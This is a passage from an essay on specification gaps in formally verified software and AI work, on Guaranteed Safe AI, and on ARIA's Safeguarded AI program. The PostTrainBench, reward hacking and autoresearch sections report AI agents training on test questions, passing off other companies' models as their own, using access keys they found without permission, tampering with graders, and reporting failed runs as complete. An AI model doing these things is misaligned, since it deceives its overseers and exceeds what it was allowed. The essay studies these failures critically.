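| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last column rules out both wrong answers. In Lean, the extra condition is `(mySort xs).Perm xs`, meaning that the output is a rearrangement of the input. This condition and the one about order together allow exactly one output for each list. A reader who has checked both conditions can ignore the program, however complicated it is, just as a reader of Fermat's Last Theorem can ignore the proof.

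With the weaker specification, the reader would have to look at the program too. The function `mySort` appears in the theorem, so Lean Compass would put it in the review set, as it did with the constructions in the XMSS signature project.

### Specifications written for one program

Most programs, unlike sorting, have no standard specification. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss a variant of sorting that sorts only the elements at positions divisible by three. Its specification needs three conditions: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the elements at those positions are in order, and the other elements stay where they were. Experts took several person-weeks to write specifications like this for all 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Yang and colleagues say that writing a precise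 specification often takes more effort than verifying the program.

A mistake can make a specification's precondition or postcondition too strong or too weak. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of an AI-written specification that the verifier accepted, for a function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition is too strong because it excludes valid inputs such as "+". The postcondition covers only lowercase letters and requires only that the result be some capital letter, which is too weak to rule out a function that turns "a" into "Q".

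Mathematicians can check a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis against a century of textbooks, but there may be nothing to check a new program's formal specification against except a few sentences of English and what their writer intended.

### Networks, disks and users

A specification also rests on assumptions about the world outside the program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep data on several servers at once: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

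| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Most came from false assumptions:

- Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. An old update could arrive twice and overwrite a newer one.
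- Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.
- A user could put a line break in a request to Verdi. The server then treated the request as two commands and gave wrong answers to later ones.
- One Verdi function, which a tool had generated from verified code, ran out of memory when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The proof didn't consider how much memory the function would use.

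A mathematical proof has no counterpart to these failures. Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't become false when a disk fills up.

The more serious specification bug was in IronFleet. Messages can arrive twice, so its servers included code to avoid carrying out a request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that the guarantee they had proved, a standard one called linearizability, didn't cover repeated requests as they understood the term. Fonseca and colleagues, experts in the same field, counted it as a bug because applications generally expect such protection.

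One of the tool bugs made IronFleet's build program report success for any code if the underlying prover crashed. Another bug, a set of incompatible files in the IronFleet download, made the prover crash.

The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none. By comparison, 12 of the 555 bug reports they sampled from four widely used unverified systems concerned protocols. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. Still, verification seems to have worked on the parts it covered.

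### How often AI-written verified code has the wrong specification

AI systems can now write programs together with their proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs that provably met them. Between them, the models solved 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny (the last two are verifiers that find much of the proof automatically). The researchers then inspected a small random sample of the successes. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI system had translated badly from another language. Nearly a quarter of the sampled programs had therefore been proved to meet a specification other than the intended one.

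Human-written specifications can be worse. *CLEVER* (2025) introduced 161 Lean problems with reference specifications written by people, and the best AI systems at the time solved one of them from start to finish. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters audited the benchmark with newer AI agents and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. The CLEVER team reviewed every finding and accepted them all.

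In 15 of the faulty references, the author wrote "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose a function should return the largest element of any non-empty list. With this mistake, the specification would require that the list isn't empty and that the output is its largest element. No program could meet that for an empty list, so anyone who tried to prove a program correct would discover the problem.

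Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. For most of the rest, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the specification.

The agents did much better when they wrote the specifications themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems in at least one of its runs. The agents also judged validity themselves, but Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's verdicts and found them reliable. The problems are short exercises with clear descriptions, but 13 of the descriptions could still reasonably be read in a way that differed from the reference.

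Results are less encouraging when the AI system also sees a program that may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, with a description of what each should do. Of these programs, 500 were correct and 903 were wrong. The models wrote a specification for each program, and a verifier checked the program against it. Ideally, every correct program would pass and every wrong one would fail.

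| Model | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 | 33 of 903 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 | 69 of 903 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 | 83 of 903 |

With GPT-5.4-mini, more than half of the programs that passed were wrong. That share partly reflects the benchmark, which has nearly two wrong programs for every correct one, but even GPT-5.5's specifications passed 33 wrong programs. In most of these cases, the model had copied the program's error into the specification. Each model wrote a specification that matched the description and exposed the error for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the models might do better with it on.

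A program can also be called "verified" without having any real specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier method for generating verified code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had confirmed, for example, that these programs would finish running, but not that their answers were right.

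Vempaty and colleagues' own method requires every program to meet a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. In their simplest example, a function should return the largest number in a list. If the specification, `MaxCorrect`, requires only that the output is not negative, a function that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes.

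These rates don't combine into one estimate, and a low score may not mean that the specifications are bad. Yang and colleagues, for instance, counted a specification as good only if an AI prover could show that it accepted a long list of correct examples and could not show that it accepted any wrong ones. The best model's specifications passed 28% of the time. But the best prover succeeded for only 30% of the experts' specifications, even when tested on the correct examples alone, so much of the difficulty was in the proving.

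### Why the gap may be manageable

A specification can be tested before anyone has written a program. For example, a specification for sorting that only requires the output to be in order accepts [] as the result of sorting [3, 1, 3], so testing that one pair reveals the mistake. *VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, uses such tests when its provers can't determine whether a specification is right. A specification demands too much if it rejects a correct input-output pair, and allows too much if it accepts an incorrect one.

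Fonseca and colleagues also tested specifications with a tool that disables parts of a program's code at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. The tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet, although it needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on which function it altered. Altogether, their tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

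Reuse also reduces the human checking needed. Thousands of programs sort lists, and all of them can share the same two reviewed conditions. The specification stays the same length even when a programmer replaces a simple algorithm with a faster, more intricate one. For widely used components, a few careful reviewers could check the specification for everyone, as Mathlib's reviewers do for the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis.

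One programming mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary software, but in the verified part of a system, a mistake gets through only if a flaw in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it. Fonseca and colleagues give this as a reason they found no protocol bugs.

### Why it may be wider than in mathematics

An AI system can't change a theorem already stated in Mathlib, but one that writes verified software chooses the program, so it can exploit any requirement missing from the specification. Some systems write the specification as well. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested models this way on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, and found that the specifications were a major bottleneck and that more sophisticated ones did not necessarily lead to more successful proofs. A developer who rewards a model only for passing the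 verifier may therefore encourage weak specifications.

Tests expose some weak specifications more easily than others. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an AI-written check that a list's length is at least zero, which is true of every list. Trying an incorrect example exposes the weakness, because the check accepts it. It is much harder to think of a test for a repeated network message if nobody has considered that messages might repeat.

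Assumptions about the environment can also stop being true after the review. A company may move a program to a new network or start sending it larger files. The proof will still be valid, but it may no longer apply, so someone has to recheck the assumptions after such changes. Mathematical theorems don't need this rechecking because they don't depend on an operating environment.

The gap looks much like the one in mathematics for a small, self-contained function with a familiar purpose, and tests may make it easier to close. It looks wider for a whole system that depends on networks and users, though the evidence for this is mostly the 2017 study of three prototypes. The recent benchmarks consist largely of short exercises.

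### Evidence from software in use

Researchers could settle more of this question by following verified programs that people rely on. For each failure over a few years, they would record whether the cause was the code, the specification, an assumption about the environment or a verification tool. They would also record the size of each program and its specification, and how long people spent reviewing the specification.

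If specifications stayed short as programs grew, and few failures came from the specifications or the environment, reading the specification would be a good substitute for reading the code. If large systems kept failing because of missing requirements or false assumptions, reviewers would need to spend more time on the system's environment than on its proof. Researchers could also delete one requirement from each of a set of sound specifications, such as the condition that sorting a list keeps all its elements, and measure how often reviewers notice the omission with and without test examples. That would show how much test examples help reviewers find missing requirements before anyone runs the software.

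## Whether the gap carries over to AI work without a formal specification

A verified program has a specification that software can check it against, but most work that people give to AI systems has only a written request and perhaps a test or scoring rule that stands in for it. The argument for applying the lesson from Lean here is that passing an automatic check shows only that the work meets a target somebody wrote down. A person still has to judge whether that target is what anyone wanted, just as someone has to notice that 3/2 = 1 was not the intended claim.

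Ordinary targets also depend on definitions, and these can go wrong in much the same way as definitions in Lean.

### A tutoring experiment

Suppose a school asks an AI agent to find out whether a tutoring program improves pupils' mathematics. The agent's target is to compare the average test scores of 50 tutored pupils with those of 50 others. Separate software checks the agent's work by recalculating the averages from the data.

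Someone has to define "tutored pupils". If it means pupils who completed the program, dropouts aren't counted. Suppose the tutoring has no effect, and both groups would average 60 points if everyone took the test. The ten weakest tutored pupils, who would have averaged 40, drop out. The remaining 40 pupils average 65, because (40 × 65 + 10 × 40)/50 = 60. The agent reports an improvement of 5 points, and the recalculation gives the same figure.

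A careful reader of the definition could catch this. But the automatic check would also miss it if an agent invented some of the scores, and reading the definition wouldn't reveal that.

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite research on both kinds of failure. Automated verifiers with access to an experiment's logs caught nearly all the execution failures that researchers had planted, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. In a test of 97 scientific workflows, three-quarters of the failed runs in one setup ended with a message that the work was complete. Newer models fail less often on tasks like these, but that doesn't show whether they report their remaining failures honestly.

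### A memo on speed cameras

Suppose a city council wants a two-page memo on whether to buy more speed cameras. Its checklist requires a recommendation, a cost, and a source for every figure, and an AI judge can check each item. But the definitions behind the checklist are less clear, so "cost" might leave out ten years of maintenance, and a source might count as supporting a figure merely because the figure appears in it.

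Suppose the memo accurately cites a source showing that accidents fell by 20% on roads with cameras. If accidents also fell by 20% on roads without cameras, the claim is true but gives the council no reason to buy cameras. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 critique of plans to prove AI systems safe, Andrew Dickson argues more generally that misinformation is hard to define precisely enough for a machine to check, because true statements and genuine photographs can mislead people when presented out of context.

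The council could add a rule that every such figure needs a comparison with other roads. That would fix this memo, but a memo on housing would need different rules. The checklist also can't reveal that a lower speed limit would have been cheaper than cameras if nobody thought to ask about it. In a study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, AI agents that reviewed student projects similarly caught technical problems reliably but missed problems of interpretation and context.

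### A model trained for one test

The third task has a numerical target. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a base model, which is a language model not yet trained to follow instructions. Each agent had ten hours on one high-end chip to train the model to score as high as possible on a particular benchmark.

One of the benchmarks tests function calling, the ability to turn a request into a correctly written command for another program. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, while Google's own trained version scored 67%. The agent had optimized for this test alone, whereas Google had built a general-purpose model. The score doesn't measure whether the agent's model can still hold a conversation or refuse a dangerous request. The test also used only a set of simple calls, so it was narrower than the term "function calling"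 suggests.

The scores also depended, less obviously, on the definition of a wrong answer, which included any answer in the wrong format. As a result, one base model got 8.5% on a multiple-choice science test where random guessing would get 25%. Across all the benchmarks, the base models averaged 7.5%. When the researchers changed the prompt format and included a few examples, the average rose to 18.1% without any training. The best agent reached 23.2%, so much of its apparent gain may have come from teaching models how to present their answers. The companies' own versions averaged 51.1%.

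### Why people still have to check the work

These examples support the argument that people must judge the target, but they also show a limit of the comparison with mathematics. A reader of Fermat's Last Theorem can rely on the kernel to check the proof and can trust that terms such as "power" and "natural number" have fixed meanings. Most work lacks such an exact checker and such stable vocabulary, so people have to check the work as well as the target.

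A benchmark score doesn't show how an agent obtained it. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on the test questions. Others downloaded a model its developer had already trained and submitted it as their own. Some used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Rank and colleagues therefore had an AI judge inspect each run for forbidden training data and substituted models. But according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the PostTrainBench team later had to audit its leaderboard again, after agents had built training data around the test questions and copied the behavior of other companies' models.

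Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the literal terms of a test without achieving its purpose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that graded them. The models took the shortcuts 0% to 13.9% of the time, depending on the model. In 72% of the cases where a model took a shortcut, it had written out a reason, often treating the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on difficult ones, which are also the hardest for people to check.

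Rules against particular shortcuts help. When *BAITBENCH* (2026) removed four such rules from the *PostTrainBench* instructions in preliminary experiments, the agent trained on the test set in several runs. But *BAITBENCH* also points out that any list of such rules "will always be non-exhaustive". Monitoring the agents is unreliable too. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, every AI model tested missed many of the reward hacks in complete records of research runs. During training, an undetected hack can reinforce cheating, just as a bug in a proof checker can.

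People who read the finished work can disagree with an automatic check. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on open research problems. It completed much of the engineering, but the experts who read its two papers rejected both. Another system using the same model did much better, and the people who reviewed its papers judged them about as good as accepted conference papers.

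### The proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI

If the missing checker is the problem, one response is to build one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending proof from mathematics and software to the effects of AI systems on the world. They argued that testing can't rule out failures nobody has found. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative has three parts:

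- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system controls the drain valve of a water tank 10 meters high. The specification is that the water never rises above 10 meters. In the world model, rain adds at most 1 meter an hour, the valve takes an hour to open, and an open valve drains water faster than rain can add it. If the system starts to open the valve whenever the water reaches 8 meters, a verifier can prove that the level never passes 9.

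In a footnote to the proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that people need not understand the AI system or the proof, only the verifier's code, which can be a few hundred lines long. But people also have to judge the world model and the specification. If a storm adds 3 meters an hour, the tank overflows even though the proof about the world model is still valid. If the valve empties onto a neighbor's field, the system floods the field without violating the specification.

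Dalrymple and colleagues recognized this difficulty. "Harm" is vague, and people may replace it with something easier to measure that normally goes along with it. That measure can stop tracking harm once a capable system optimizes for it. This is Goodhart's law, often summarized as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A more capable system may therefore need a more accurate specification.

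### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Engineers had used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had proved nothing about the landing. He cited an analysis that attributed only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software. He also doubted that anyone could model the most serious threats. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

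Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be cautious without being exact. The tank's designers can allow for any rain up to 3 meters an hour, without forecasting it, and start opening the valve at 7 meters, although the tank will then store less water. Similarly, she argued, it would be enough to show that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell to show that it can't infect people, without simulating a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

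Her reply answers the demand for a complete simulation but doesn't settle how to define harm. Dickson had also mentioned DNA inserted directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, which a test for viral infection wouldn't cover.

Dickson further claimed that the proposal's supporters expected to guarantee failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal relies on quantified limits instead. Dalrymple and colleagues gave a simple example. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a rule proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

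(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With a failure probability of ε = 0.001 per step, the chance of staying safe is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Ammann suggested proving safety for short periods and switching to a simpler backup system if observations stop matching the world model. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that such monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee assumes that the world model is right, and monitoring tests that assumption.

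In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the proposal hadn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". The proposal's answer was that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people inspect them. Both points are right, and moving the problem is worthwhile if the assumptions are easier to check than the system. They are easier to check for the tank, but may not be for other systems.

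In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, wrote that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety is provable. This partly answers Young, who argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that there are limits in principle to specifying correct behavior. A commenter agreed that one could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, which is a requirement on the program's own behavior. But in the harder case, nobody knows how to specify that a program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database server, because that would require knowing everything outside the program that could go wrong.

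Ammann conceded part of this. She thought the approach suited electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. The same limit would apply to the council's memo.

Dickson also asked how anyone could know that a proof described the particular machine in front of them. Ammann proposed tying the proof to the system cryptographically, though she acknowledged that people would still need to trust the hardware. This question doesn't arise for a theorem in Lean, because the kernel checks the exported proof itself.

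### Where the program stands in 2026

The main test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a program that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government research funder. It has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that proofs could make AI systems safe in important industries, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

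Those plans have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had canceled funding for a team to develop specialized AI for the project because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. He also argued that a proof kernel is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

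Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, moved £18 million from that work to verification tools. It describes timely international agreement on a gatekeeper as less likely than before and makes cybersecurity its first application. There is good evidence that verification helps in cybersecurity. In an earlier American program, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann now directs the Safeguarded AI program, with Dalrymple as an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program was still inviting proposals in the fall of 2026, with decisions due on November 30.

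According to the 2026 plan, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI systems take over the proofs, which is close to the lesson from Lean. The program is therefore funding tools that help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It is also asking whose preferences a specification should reflect. Mathematicians don't face that question when they define a prime number, but it does arise when someone has to decide how much risk of a power cut is acceptable.

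### What carries over from Lean

Three habits from formal mathematics should help with other AI work.

Small, reviewed targets are useful because people can read them closely. If the school put its definition of "tutored pupils" in a one-page plan, a reviewer would have a fair chance of asking about dropouts. Dalrymple and colleagues gave a similar example for safety, a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That guarantee is much narrower than a guarantee of never causing harm, and people can check it.

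Reusing definitions also reduces the amount of human checking. If every school counted all the pupils it had assigned to tutoring, including those who dropped out, researchers could review that definition once. But some targets, such as benchmarks, become less informative once agents have trained on their questions. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't have this problem, because it means the same thing however many AI systems have read it.

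If someone other than the agent writes the target, the agent can't choose a definition that suits its results. For example, someone else should decide which pupils to include before anyone sees the scores.

Readers can skip the details of a machine-checked proof, but they can't ignore the work behind AI results that have no formal specification. The tutoring data could be invented, the memo could leave out the comparison that matters, and the trained model could be somebody else's. These results also can't be rechecked as easily. Anyone with the right computer can run another kernel on a proof, but repeating the tutoring experiment would take another 100 pupils and another term.

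### Testing the transfer

Researchers could plant errors to test reviewers of Lean statements, and the same method could show how much of the work people still have to check. They would collect Lean proofs, experiments, policy memos and trained models, each with a written target. They would plant some faults in the targets, such as a definition that leaves out dropouts, and others in the work, such as invented data. Every faulty item would have to pass its automatic check, so the Lean items could have faults only in their statements and definitions.

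Reviewers with relevant expertise would decide whether to rely on each result. A random half of them would see only the target, its definitions and the outcome of the automatic check, while the rest would also see the work. Everyone would have the same amount of time, and the researchers would count the faulty results each group accepted and the sound ones it rejected.

For Lean proofs, letting reviewers see the proof as well as the statement should make little difference, and it might even distract them from the statement. If the same were true of experiments, people could safely concentrate on the targets there too. If reviewers who saw only the target accepted 60% of the faulty experiments and those who saw everything accepted 30%, reading the work would have caught half of the faults the others missed. Repeating the study with better automatic checks, such as ones that read experiment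 logs, would show whether that difference shrinks as the checkers improve. The answer could well differ between tasks, since reading logs can confirm that a program ran but can't reveal that a memo left out the most important comparison.
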